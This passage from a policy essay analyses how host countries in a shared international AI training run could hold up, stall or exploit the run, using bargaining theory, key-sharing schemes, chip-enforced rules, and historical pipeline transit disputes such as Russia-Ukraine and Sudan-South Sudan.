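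The finished model was clearly worse than one trained in a single place. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unfamiliar text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the centralised version. Google found no comparable gap in its larger models, and its tests suggest that the method does relatively better with more training data. The gap may therefore be small at frontier scale, but nobody has published results from a frontier run that lost a quarter of its sites midway.

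A host might also switch its site off and on instead of leaving. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites training a tiny network of 22,000 parameters. When each site missed 10% of the synchronisation rounds, the final error rose by about 2%. When each missed roughly a quarter, it rose by 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long. Missed rounds did less harm to a small language model, though only early in its training. These figures are too rough to apply to a frontier run, but they suggest that repeated interruptions can worsen the trained model as well as delay the run.

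A host that leaves a DiLoCo run keeps a full copy of the model, at most slightly out of date, as it would under data parallelism. The remaining hosts also have full copies, so they can resume quickly unless the synchroniser was in the country that left. In Google's design, the synchroniser holds the master copy of the weights and runs on ordinary processors. So a country with no AI chips of its own could host the synchroniser and be able to stop the run. The partners can avoid this by keeping a standby synchroniser and its checkpoints in another country.

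They may also be able to divide the model between sites while synchronising only rarely. *FoMoE* (2026) presents a way to do this for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only some of them for each piece of text. Each site could then hold only some of the sub-networks, which would reduce what a departing host could take, but the other hosts would need their own copies of whatever it held to continue the run.

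### Encrypted checkpoints and key shares

Every site can store the whole model without being able to read it if the partners encrypt each checkpoint and divide the key among the hosts. A host that leaves then has one key share and a file it cannot open, while the others have the same file and the remaining shares. They can continue only if those shares are enough to rebuild the key.

The chips need readable weights to train, so encrypted storage is not enough to protect the weights from a government that controls the building. The partners would also have to protect them inside the running machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one option, which is to encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. But even the most advanced secure hardware relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights, according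 to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Key shares therefore protect a stored checkpoint much better than a model in training.

A host's key share gives it a veto only when someone needs the key. If the chips keep the key after the run starts, the host cannot interrupt training by withholding its share, but it can prevent a restart, and large runs restart often. The designers could let the machines restart without new approval, but a government that seized the machines could then restart them too.

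If every share is necessary, no host can decrypt the checkpoint without the consent of all the others, and any host can end the run. In the 100-day example, if such a host leaves on day 60, its partners lose all 60 days of work instead of being delayed by 13 days, even if the host supplied no computing power. Its leverage doesn't shrink as the run proceeds, and after day 100 it can still stop anyone from decrypting the finished model.

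### Resisting seizure and resisting hold-up

Dividing a system so that a stolen part is useless also makes each part indispensable. This conflict arises with any technology, because a group of hosts that has everything it needs to finish the model without the others can also take the model from them.

Partners can still choose how many hosts it takes to assemble the complete model. Suppose they split the model into six parts and give each part to a different pair of the four hosts. Any three hosts then hold all six parts between them, but any two are missing the part held by the other pair. The run can therefore continue if one host leaves, and stealing the complete model takes three hosts.

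Threshold key sharing, as in Forethought's six-of-nine rule, achieves the same result without dividing the model. The partners split the key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it. It takes n − k + 1 hosts to block decryption by refusing, and k colluding hosts to decrypt the model without permission. These two numbers add to n + 1, so making hold-up harder makes collusion easier.

With four hosts, the choices are as follows. The last column applies the Shapley value to the earlier example of a $60bn model.

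| Shares needed | Hosts that must refuse to block decryption | Hosts that must collude to decrypt | The project's result after sunk costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 1 | +$10bn |
| 2 of 4 | 3 | 2 | $0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 3 | −$10bn |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 | −$20bn |

The two-share rule lets the partners break even, but it also lets any two hosts decrypt the model. Partners who divided the run because they feared seizure may not accept that. The three-share rule could cost them much less than the table shows if the hosts compete with one another.

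With more hosts, the partners can withstand both more refusals and more collusion. If shares from k of the n hosts are required, the partners can withstand up to n − k refusals and k − 1 colluding hosts. Withstanding r refusals and c colluders therefore requires at least r + c + 1 hosts. Four hosts under a three-share rule can withstand one refusal and two colluders, while nine under the six-share rule can withstand three refusals and five colluders. But close allies may act together, so nine host states may amount to only three or four independent decision-makers.

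Collusion is also harder to detect than refusal. A host that withholds its share has to do so openly, but several hosts could secretly combine copies of their shares and decrypt an old checkpoint. Changing the key later would not protect a checkpoint they had already copied.

Under the three-of-four rule, the partners can continue after one host leaves, but any of the remaining three can then stop the run by withholding its share. They can issue new shares under a two-of-three rule, but only if all three agree to use their old shares to do it. So the second host to make demands could ask for much more than the first, unless the partners had arranged replacement shares in advance.

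The states that stay may have enough key shares but too few chips. If the United States left Forethought's project, the other eight founders could still decrypt the weights, but they would have only half the computers, so the remaining work would take twice as long.

The redundancy that prevents hold-up can also prevent a safety halt. If inspectors in one country find that the model is dangerous and shut down their site, the other three can resume training from a checkpoint. Kryś and colleagues raise a more extreme case, in which a network with no central coordinator might leave governments no obvious place to intervene. No training system had fully eliminated the coordinator when they wrote in 2025.

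### What spare capacity costs

A spare site, like a bypass pipeline, reduces the damage one country can do by closing its own. Suppose the partners in the 100-day example can bring in a replacement of equal size ten days after the host leaves. The three remaining sites do 7.5 days' worth of work in that time, and the full group finishes the other 32.5 at the normal speed. The model is finished 2.5 days late instead of 13.

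Keeping enough spare capacity to replace a host can be very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the 10-gigawatt project would need about $90bn of data-centre construction and $150bn of server racks. At those prices, a spare for one of four equal sites would cost $60bn, a quarter of the original bill. With 23 equal sites, a spare would cost about $10bn, or 4%. But the number of countries matters more than the number of sites, because one government can close all the sites on its territory. If one host had half the computing power, enough spare capacity to replace it fully would cost half as much as the whole project.

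A spare site could serve customers with finished models until the run needed it. The partners would then lose some revenue, and they could not rely on the site for other work. Decoupled DiLoCo makes this more practical because new sites can join without stopping the others. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues doubled the number of sites for half of the total computation and cut training time by a quarter, with no clear loss of quality. Data parallelism gained nothing from the same extra capacity.

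Even so, $60bn is a lot to pay to avoid eleven days of delay. At the current pace, the computing power used in frontier runs grows by about 6% in 13 days, so partners might reasonably accept the delay. They have more reason to pay for encrypted checkpoints in several countries, a standby synchroniser and a key they can still use if one partner refuses to cooperate. These cost far less than a data centre, and without them a single departure could end the run.

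## When would a host carry out its threat?

Spare sites and usable keys limit what a host can demand, and many hosts would also hurt themselves by stopping the run. Suppose a host has a right to 5% of the net proceeds in the earlier example, where finishing the model is worth $50bn. It threatens to end the run unless its partners pay it another $5bn, and they refuse. The host can carry out the threat and lose its $2.5bn share, or back down and keep it. It will probably back down, and partners who foresee this won't pay.

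Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reached the same conclusion about threats in general. A threat cannot extract money if the threatener cannot commit to it in advance and would lose by carrying it out. By contrast, the hosts in the earlier bargaining examples had no share of the proceeds except what they could bargain for, so they would lose nothing they already had by stopping the run.

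A share in the proceeds gives a host a reason not to stop the run only if it expects to receive that share. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first country to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may become so powerful that nobody can hold it to earlier agreements. A host that sees a one-in-five chance of collecting its $2.5bn gives up only $0.5bn in expectation by ending the run. It may also see its power to stop the run as its last leverage. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the same logic in preventive wars, where a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A host in that position might stop a nearly finished run to obtain guarantees, and its partners' promises would do little to reassure it.

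### Making a costly threat believable

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying more would then leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

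Governments can bind themselves through their legislatures. A host's parliament could pass a law that ends the data centre's licence on 1 June unless the host's share of the proceeds doubles, and then go into recess. Ministers could truthfully tell the partners that they had no power to extend the licence. Schelling gave a similar example of American negotiators whose position is firm because Congress will not meet in time to change the law.

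A host's commitment to halt the run is rarely perfect. If the law lets ministers extend the run's licence in an emergency, the partners will expect them to use that power. The partners can also commit themselves, for example by signing a treaty that forbids paying a host that threatens a halt. If each side commits itself before learning what the other has done, the run stops even though everyone would have preferred a deal.

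A host can also threaten the run a little at a time. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) answered Shavell and Spier by showing that even a threat that would hurt both sides can extract payments if the threatener can carry it out in small parts, or take a step that only might lead to disaster. Its example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries, so the French court did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints, and France responded with an allowance and permission to stay in London.

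A host can do something similar by switching off its site for a day. Suppose this has a 2% chance of making the project collapse, perhaps because another member walks out in anger, and that a collapse would cost the host $2.5bn. The host's expected loss is 2% of that, or $50m. If the partners would otherwise respond by paying $500m, its expected gain is 98% of that, or $490m. The host therefore gains $440m on average from the one-day shutdown, although it would lose the full $2.5bn by ending the run.

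Whether a host carries out its threat depends on how its partners respond. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the victim pays because it expects further punishment, and the threatener punishes because it would otherwise lose its credibility and all future payments. Other patterns of behaviour are also stable in the model, and in some of them the threatener takes the dangerous step every few years and sometimes causes the disaster. The model shows that a threat can work even when carrying it out would harm the threatener, but it doesn't predict how often such threats will work.

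A host with many other disputes may have a further reason to act against its immediate interest. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models an extorter that faces a series of targets, each of whom sees how it treated the previous ones. The targets suspect that it may be the kind that always punishes a refusal. Even if it is not, it can gain by punishing early refusals so that later targets pay. In a numerical example with ten targets, punishing reduces the extorter's payoff by 1 and the target's by 1.3. An extorter that is only pretending to be tough would still punish any refusal by the first six targets with certainty. It then becomes less likely to punish, and it never punishes the last target.

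A large state that bargains with many others over military bases, gas and trade could halt a run it would rather finish, to protect its reputation for carrying out threats. In the model, each target plays only once, so it has no reputation to protect. But the partners in a shared run will deal with the host again, and with other hosts, so they have a similar reason to refuse its demands.

### Why one payment may not be enough

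Some hosts would gain by closing their sites, because they could sell the electricity for more elsewhere or use the chips themselves. Their threats are believable, but a single payment will not end them. Suppose closing a site would be worth $1bn to its host and would cost the partners $20bn. If the partners pay the host $1bn today to keep the site open, closing it will still be worth $1bn to the host tomorrow, so the host has no reason to keep its promise unless it expects something more.

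Shavell and Spier found that a stream of payments can solve this problem if the relationship has no fixed end. The host leaves the site open because closing it would end the payments. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, shows that the monthly payment can be anything from (1 − δ)b to (1 − δ)v, where b is what closing is worth to the host, v is what it costs the victim, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next month. With a discount of 1% a month, δ is 0.99, so the partners in this example would pay between $10m and $200m a month. As in the one-off bargain, the exact amount within that range depends on negotiation.

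If both sides knew which month was the last, this arrangement would break down in that month, and therefore in the month before it, and so on back to the start. A training run has a planned end, but the partners may still need the host afterwards to decrypt the finished model or train the next one, so the open-ended version is probably closer to their situation.

Shavell and Spier also assumed that the threatener could act only once. This assumption fits a host that destroys its chips, but a host that cuts the power can restore it, collect a payment and cut it again.

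The prospect of repeated demands affects what the partners build. Choi and Thum (1998), in *The Economics of Repeated Extortion*, studied corrupt officials who demand more from entrepreneurs who have already invested. They found that the officials' inability to promise restraint deters no additional entrepreneurs from entering the market, because the officials can lower their first demand to compensate. But that result assumes the entrepreneurs cannot choose their technology. The partners in a shared run can, and might prefer rented sites or movable equipment even at a higher cost.

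What the partners hand over also matters, because chips, engineers or a copy of the weights make a host better able to continue alone, while cash makes it richer. Schwarz and Sonin gave an example in which tribute strengthens the country that receives it. War would initially be worth 1 a year to that country, but each payment raises the value of war and therefore the next demand, so the tribute climbs towards about 1.62 a year. The two sides can still keep the peace if they care only about the expected amounts, but if the weaker side especially fears very large losses, it may prefer to fight early. Fearon made a similar point about Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union before the two countries went to war in 1939, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

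The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in can cost much more than the sum demanded, because other hosts may copy a successful demand. In a run with four hosts in similar positions, a $1bn concession could cost the partners $4bn.

Partners can reduce the value of a threat by ensuring that a halt would leave the host worse off. A host that stands to gain $1bn by closing its site would lose overall if the partners then excluded it from a later project worth $2bn to it. But excluding a useful host would also hurt the partners, so their threat to retaliate has the same credibility problem as the host's threat to halt. Schelling's answer was to break a large punishment into small ones. Recipients may not believe a donor that threatens to end all foreign aid, but a donor that cuts aid slightly after each misuse can show that it will carry out its threats. In a shared run,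 the partners could take a small part of the host's share for each day of an unjustified stoppage.

### A host that wants the delay

A stalling host wants the stoppage itself, so it does not have to convince anyone that it will act. Let L be the members' total loss from a month's delay, a the fraction of that loss the host bears, and G the host's gain from the delay through its own AI programme or an ally's. The host prefers a standstill when G is greater than aL.

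Suppose that L is $3bn, a is 5% and G is $1bn. Each month of delay costs the host $0.15bn and brings it $1bn, so it gains $0.85bn by stalling, even if it demands nothing. The other members lose the remaining $2.85bn. They could therefore buy the host off with any monthly payment between $0.85bn and $2.85bn, and splitting the gains from a deal evenly would make the payment $1.85bn.

In general, the host will accept no less than G − aL, and the others will pay no more than (1 − a)L. A payment can benefit both sides only when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to G < L. Because the host's share, a, cancels out, it doesn't affect whether such a payment exists, although a larger share makes the host less likely to stall.

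| Host's monthly gain from delay (G) | Does the host stall? | Monthly payment that benefits both sides |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn | No | None needed |
| $1bn | Yes | $0.85bn to $2.85bn |
| $2.5bn | Yes | $2.35bn to $2.85bn |
| $3bn or more | Yes | None exists |

In a run of any size, it is impossible to give every host a large enough share to prevent stalling. If G is $1bn, a host would need more than a third of the total, and at most two members can have that much. In Forethought's proposal, the eight founders other than the United States hold an average of just under 2% each. If members bore the cost of delay in proportion to their equity, a month's delay would cost such a founder about $56m, and any larger gain elsewhere would make stalling worthwhile. The true cost would probably be higher, since founders would also benefit from the model in ways their equity doesn't measure.

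A host with no programme or close ally of its own may still stall if a rival pays it to. The host would want at least $0.15bn a month from the rival to cover its own loss, and the other members could offer it up to $2.85bn a month to continue. The rival can outbid them only if the delay is worth more to it than the sum of these amounts, $3bn a month, which is again L.

No deal is possible when G is at least L. This could happen in a race where the participants care only about their relative position, because any advantage the members lose goes to their rival. If the host counts the rival's gain as its own, G equals L, and the smallest payment it would accept equals what the others lose from the delay. *Schelling on bargaining* excludes such games of pure conflict from bargaining because they have no joint gain to divide.

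Real races probably leave more to bargain over. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and treats the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence separately from the size of the winner's advantage. Both states can lose if the technology escapes control, however much they care about beating each other. The members and their rival might therefore agree to both pause when no payment would satisfy the host. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on a possible pause between the United States and China, describes one in which both stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research, so neither falls behind the other by pausing. If the host's ally also stops, the ally no longer gains from the delay, and G falls towards zero.

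But the ally has to agree to stop, and someone has to check that it has. The value of delay can also change during a run. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that when development slows late in a period of rapid AI progress, the follower can catch up with the leader at a high level of capability. A host might gain little from stalling an early, ordinary run but a great deal from stalling the last one before a breakthrough.

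### When the host says the run is dangerous

A host that wants to stall can cite safety, as a host with real concerns would, and it may not even have to start the stoppage itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that if an agreement can end only when a particular state joins a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over whether the agreement stays in force. Similarly, if all the hosts agree to a safety halt and each must approve the restart, any one of them can prolong the halt by asking for another test.

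Fearon's work on war explains why talking may not show whether a state would carry out its threat. States know more than others do about their own strength and determination, and they can gain by misrepresenting both. In his model, if a government loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side generally behaves the same way whatever it hears, because every government would choose the words that brought it the best treatment. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect on Germany's leaders, who knew that Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing.

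Partners who suspect a pretext may still have good reason to accept the halt. Suppose a run becomes dangerous in one month out of 20. The host always reports the danger, but it also invents one in a fifth of the safe months. Over 20 months it would raise one real alarm and about four false ones, so about 21% of its alarms would be real. If a month's halt costs the partners $3bn and would avert the danger, they should accept it whenever a real danger would cost them more than about $14bn. Many supporters of shared runs fear far greater harms than that, and a host can exploit partners more easily when they take the risks of AI seriously.

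The partners could decide to ignore the host's threats after several false alarms, but they would then also ignore a real threat. Fearon showed that even rational governments may run some risk of war when they don't know how much the other side would tolerate. Partners who refuse a demand because they think the host is bluffing will sometimes be wrong, and the host will carry out its threat.

An honest host that has its own AI programme can try to show its sincerity by pausing that programme and admitting inspectors for as long as the shared run is stopped. A host that was stalling so that its own programme could catch up would not offer this. The pause is better evidence than a minister's speech, but it proves little when the delay would benefit an ally whose laboratories the host doesn't control.

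The host could also present its evidence, but sometimes it will be reluctant to. It might have learned of a danger by spying on a partner's laboratory, or others might learn from its test results how to misuse the model. Before Japan's war with Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders faced a similar problem. They knew their army was stronger than the Russians believed, but they could not explain how they planned to win without making victory less likely. Independent reviewers could examine the host's evidence in confidence, and a deposit that the host forfeits for a false claim would make pretexts more expensive.

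A host can hide stalling behind a safety claim somewhat more easily than extortion, because to extort its partners it must tell them what would make the concern go away. Schelling noted that publicity can prevent a negotiator from communicating a threat that would look bad in public. He also argued that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". The run's governing council could therefore be required to publish every exchange about a halt and be given no authority to discuss unrelated issues such as steel tariffs. The governments could still talk privately elsewhere, and neither rule would affect a host that only wanted the delay.

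### Escaping the rules and locking everyone else in

The most dangerous refusals might come from a state that a halt no longer affects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes this possibility for flexHEG, a proposed technology in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip enforces rules that several states have agreed on.

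In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip locks down if its owner has not installed the next version by then. The expiry date stops anyone from staying on old rules indefinitely, but it also lets one state shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. If that state had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips, it could keep them running while its rivals' chips locked.

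By the inequality above, such a state has almost every reason to stall. Its share of the losses from delay is close to zero, and it gains a lead over everyone at once. It does not need to ask for money, and its partners may think it just disagrees with the proposed rules. In a shared run on such chips, a host that also had a readable checkpoint could continue training alone while the others argued about the next update.

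Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the states extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. If one signature is enough, no single state can lock the chips by refusing to sign. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the looser ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret site. If an extension needs a majority of three states, two of them can threaten to lock the chips unless the third makes concessions. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome the leverage as a way for weaker states to insist on more safety or a fairer division of the benefits.

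Their separate model of AI agreements indicates how tempting an escape could be. They value continued cooperation at 1, victory in an AI race at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at zero. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement first if it has more than about a 74% chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided. A state whose rivals' chips had all locked down might reasonably expect better odds. If it were certain to win as long as catastrophe was avoided, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed one-third to deter it.

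Aarne and Petrie think agreements that rely on verification are likely to be more stable than those enforced by the chips themselves, partly because a state that caught another cheating could respond immediately with its own chips. Under verification, chips provide proof of how they are used but do not enforce the rules. If they did enforce the rules, the state would have to find a way to unlock its chips before it could respond.

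## What have transit countries gained by closing pipelines?

Several states have stopped the flow through international pipelines, though none has halted a shared AI training run. A pipeline costs billions, cannot be moved, and is useless if any country along it closes its section. Courts cannot easily force a government to keep its section open.

The danger to a shared run may be smaller than the transit disputes in Ukraine and Sudan suggest, because those pipelines were built before the borders they cross existed. Soviet planners ran export lines through Ukraine, and Sudan connected its southern oilfields to the Red Sea, while the source and the transit territory were still in the same country, so neither transit state had to offer good terms to win the route. The members of a shared run would at least negotiate before they built anything.

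### Russia and Ukraine, 2006 and 2009

In the 2000s, Ukraine carried about 80% of Russia's gas exports to Europe and imported gas for its own use at prices far below Europe's. Gazprom wanted to raise Ukraine's price from $50 to $230 per thousand cubic metres, according to East European Gas Analysis' *Economics of Russian-Ukrainian Gas Conflict*. On 1 January 2006, with no deal in place, Gazprom withheld the gas meant for Ukraine but kept pumping gas for Europe. Deliveries to Europe then fell. Ukrainian officials denied taking the missing gas, but Pirani, Stern and Yafimava (2009), in *The Russo-Ukrainian gas dispute of January 2009*, saw only two possible explanations, that Ukraine had taken it or that Gazprom had failed to deliver it.

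The European Union had a shortfall of about 80 million cubic metres, which stored gas easily covered (European Commission, 2009, *The January 2009 Gas Supply Disruption to the EU*). After three days of talks, Gazprom agreed to sell its gas at $230 to a trading company, which would mix it with cheaper Central Asian gas and charge Ukraine $95 (Russian Life, 2006). Ukraine's transit fee rose from $1.09 to $1.60 per thousand cubic metres for each 100 km.

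Ukraine gained a lot from this. Pirani and colleagues estimate that European prices, less the cost of transport, would have come to about $210 per thousand cubic metres that year, $115 more than Ukraine paid. On imports of 53 billion cubic metres, the difference was worth about $6bn, nearly three times what Ukraine earned in transit fees. Ukraine's leverage doesn't explain all of the difference, since much of the gas came from Central Asia, where it was cheap. But Gazprom wanted to charge European prices and could not impose them on a country willing to use its near-monopoly of the route.

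The 2009 dispute was far more serious. The price and transit agreements expired on 31 December 2008. Gazprom had offered gas at $250, up from $179.50, and when the talks failed it asked for $400 to $450. On 1 January it again stopped supplying Ukraine but continued to pump gas for Europe. Ukraine took some of this gas to power the compressors that push gas along the line, and argued that without a contract it was entitled to. Gazprom called it theft and said that 65.3 million cubic metres had gone missing in four days. Naftogaz, Ukraine's state gas company, put the gap at 52.2 million over six days. Both amounts were less than a quarter of a normal day's transit.

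On 5 January Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister, agreed on television to reduce the flow. Global Issues' *RUSSIA* (2009) reports that a Kyiv court barred Naftogaz the same day from carrying Russian gas under the existing transit contract. Gazprom said Ukraine shut three of the four export lines at 2.30 the next morning. Naftogaz denied this, and Ukraine's president said Gazprom had cut the flow from 262 million cubic metres a day to 73 million. On 7 January the gas stopped completely. Gazprom said it had stopped pumping because Ukraine had closed the system. Naftogaz said it closed the system because Gazprom had already stopped pumping, at 7.44 a.m.

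Pirani and colleagues thought Gazprom had much the stronger legal case, but they lacked the full flow data and contracts to confirm it. They also called Russia's decision to cut deliveries on 5 January commercially irrational. International monitors did not take up their posts until 11 January, four days after the gas stopped. Partners in a shared run could have the same trouble establishing who halted it, because a site may drop out due to a hardware fault, a broken network link or an order from its government. They would need trusted records from every site before a dispute began.

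Ukraine could hold out because it had gas in storage, mostly in the west. Naftogaz reversed the flow in its pipelines to supply cities in the south and east, which left the network unable to carry Russian gas to Europe. Pirani and colleagues doubted that engineers could have improvised the reversal, and inferred that they had prepared for a shutdown.

The gas flowed again on 20 January, after the two companies signed ten-year contracts. Ukraine would pay 80% of a European price in 2009 and the full price from 2010. Its price for the first quarter was $360, twice its 2008 price, while the transit fee stayed at $1.70 for the year. The new gas price followed oil prices, which had collapsed, and forecasts of Ukraine's average price for 2009 ranged from $190 to $250. Ukraine may therefore have paid no more that year than it would have under Gazprom's earlier offer of $250, but it gave up the discount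 it had protected in 2006.

Pirani and colleagues estimate that the stoppage cost Gazprom about $1.5bn in sales, while Gazprom put the figure at about $2bn. The EU lost a fifth of its gas supply for two weeks, and people in parts of the Balkans could not heat their homes. Ukraine lost about $80m in transit fees (13 days at the 2008 rate of $2.2bn a year), roughly a twentieth of Gazprom's loss.

The law was little help while the gas was off. Ukraine had obligations under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects transit, but Russia had not ratified the treaty and so could not use its dispute procedure. European buyers had contracts with Gazprom but not with Ukraine. Gazprom said it would go to arbitration in Stockholm, but even a successful claim would have taken years.

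### Sudan and South Sudan, 2012

When South Sudan became independent in July 2011, it took about three-quarters of Sudan's oil production but could export it only through Sudan. The main pipeline runs 1,600 km to Port Sudan. Sudan had lost much of its revenue and asked for $32 to $36 a barrel, while South Sudan offered a transit fee of less than $1, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2013). Brookings' *South Sudan Resolving the Oil Dispute* explains that Sudan's figure also covered transport, processing and use of the port. A South Sudanese negotiator quoted in Global Issues' *SOUTH SUDAN* (2011) said Chad paid only 40 cents a barrel to get its oil to market.

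Sudan then began to take oil in place of the fees it said it was owed. It seized more than $800m worth and built a pipeline to divert crude to its own refineries, according to Egypt Oil & Gas' *Sudan lowers oil transit fee demand*. South Sudan responded in January 2012 by shutting down its entire output of 350,000 barrels a day, even though oil had provided 98% of the government's revenue.

Both economies suffered badly. Sudan's finance minister told parliament that exports were down 83% in the first quarter of 2012, according to Ahram Online's *Dispute with the south has battered Khartoum's public finances and exports* (2012). In April, South Sudanese troops briefly seized Heglig, the field that produced about half of Sudan's remaining oil. The UN Security Council threatened both countries with sanctions unless they resumed talks.

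In August 2012, South Sudan agreed to pay Sudan about $10 a barrel to export oil through its pipelines, plus about $3bn in compensation, according to The New York Times' *Sudan and South Sudan Make Progress*. The two countries signed the formal agreement on 27 September, but the oil did not flow again until April 2013.

At 350,000 barrels a day, Sudan's first demand would have brought it $4.6bn a year, South Sudan's offer less than $0.13bn, and the agreed fees about $1.3bn. The compensation was due over three and a half years, so at full output it would add almost $7 a barrel, for a total of nearly $17. This is close to the midpoint between the two opening positions, but that may be a coincidence, because negotiators choose their opening positions for effect and these two did not cover the same services. Sudan obtained far more than South Sudan had first offered, but in the process it lost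 more than a year of fees and fought a border war.

South Sudan's president said in 2011 that his country would rather wait three years for its own pipeline than pay what Sudan asked. South Sudan has not built one. A threat to bypass a transit country is less credible when the country making it has no other income while it builds another route.

### Iraq and Turkey, 2023 to 2025

Iraq won an arbitration case against Turkey in 2023, and Turkey closed Iraq's northern export route within days. Under a treaty signed in 1973, Iraq sends oil by pipeline from Kirkuk to the Turkish port of Ceyhan. From 2014, Turkey also let the Kurdistan Regional Government, which runs part of northern Iraq, export oil through the pipeline without Baghdad's consent. Iraq took the dispute to the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, where the tribunal ordered Turkey to pay about $1.5bn for the exports between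 2014 and 2018. Turkey stopped the flow, then about 450,000 barrels a day, on 25 March 2023.

Turkey said it had to inspect the line for earthquake damage, and it also wanted to negotiate over the damages award. In October 2023 it announced that the line was ready to operate. But the line stayed shut for almost two more years, largely because Baghdad, the Kurdish government and the foreign oil companies could not agree on who would sell the oil and how the companies would be paid. The flow resumed at less than half the earlier rate on 27 September 2025, after those three reached an interim deal. At the old rate, the pipeline would have carried about 410 million barrels while it was closed. Producers sold some of that oil locally at a discount.

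Turkey's gains are hard to isolate because the main obstacle was on the Iraqi side for most of the closure. Turkey also lost transit fees. In July 2025 it gave a year's notice that it would end the 1973 treaty, giving it an opportunity to seek new terms. The more useful lesson for a shared run is that one government could close the line, but several parties had to agree before it reopened. A halt might similarly revive old disagreements among the other members over who owns the model and who pays for the rest of the training.

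### What a way round is worth

Exporters often respond to a troublesome transit country by building around it. *Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) estimated how much this option was worth to Russia. It divided the profit from Russia's gas exports to north-western Europe among seven countries using the Shapley value, which gives each country the average amount it adds to the group's profit across every order in which the countries could join. In the model, a group of countries can use or build only pipelines that do not cross the territory of a country outside the group.

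If only existing pipelines count, just Russia, Ukraine and Belarus matter. If their total profit is 100, Russia and Ukraine could earn 92 without Belarus, Russia and Belarus could earn 51 without Ukraine, and no group could earn anything without Russia. Each country's share is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three could join. Ukraine adds 92 if it joins second, after Russia, 49 in each of the two orders in which it joins last, and nothing in the other three, so its share is about 32. Belarus gets about 11 and Russia about 57.

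Russia would get 50 if it faced a single transit country, so having two adds only 7. The two routes barely compete because neither has room for all the other's gas. Host states would also barely compete if the run fully occupied all their data centres.

If new pipelines were available to Russia immediately, its share of the profit would be 82%, Ukraine's 10% and Belarus's 4%. In the model, the existing pipelines could carry all the gas that customers wanted, so nobody builds anything when everyone cooperates, but the option to build still moves a quarter of the profit to Russia.

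Most of that change comes from one project, the pipeline under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany that became Nord Stream. Adding this option alone raises Russia's share from 57 to 80. Adding only a pipeline that avoids Ukraine by way of Belarus, Poland and Slovakia raises it to 59. The Baltic route was the most expensive, but Russia would need no transit country's permission to use it. The land route around Ukraine would need the consent of three other governments, and each could ask for a share of the profit.

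New pipelines take time to build, so Hubert and Ikonnikova also calculated a weighted average of the two cases. The case with new pipelines gets a weight of (1 + r)^−τ, where τ is the construction time in years and r is the discount rate. The case with only existing pipelines gets the rest. With a four-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the case with new pipelines gets a weight of 0.68, and the shares are 74.5 for Russia, 16.8 for Ukraine and 6.5 for Belarus.

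They compared these figures with the deals that the three countries made in 2001 and 2002. On their preferred assumptions, Ukraine received between 17% and 22% of the gains and Belarus about 6%. The Shapley value fits these shares fairly well. The nucleolus, a method that picks a single division from the core, predicts only 10% for Ukraine and 2.5% for Belarus. This gives some reason to prefer the Shapley figures for a shared run with four hosts, which were much less favourable than the core's. But the comparison covers only two transit countries, and other assumptions about costs and prices put Ukraine's share between 14% and 27%.

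Belarus received less than a third of its gains as transit fees and the rest as cheap gas. A host state could likewise take most of its payment in forms outside the training run's budget, such as discounted chips or early access to other models.

Some transit countries made no such gains. Slovakia and the Czech Republic, whose constitutions protect property rights, sold their pipelines to western gas importers, and transit never became an issue with Russia. In 2007, Polish courts protected Gazprom from a 2% increase in transit rates. A host government that must obey its own courts is a safer partner in a shared training run, unless the law lets it halt the run.

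*Pipeline Power* (Hubert and Cobanli, 2012) extended the analysis to more countries and compared the bargaining value of two projects, Nord Stream and South Stream, with their cost. South Stream would have crossed the Black Sea to Bulgaria, bypassing Ukraine to the south. The table shows the gain to each project's main sponsors, which for Nord Stream were Russia and Germany.

| Project | Sponsors' gain per year | Cost per year |
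|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream | €2.2bn | €1.5bn |
| South Stream, if Nord Stream did not exist | €2.2bn | €2.3bn |
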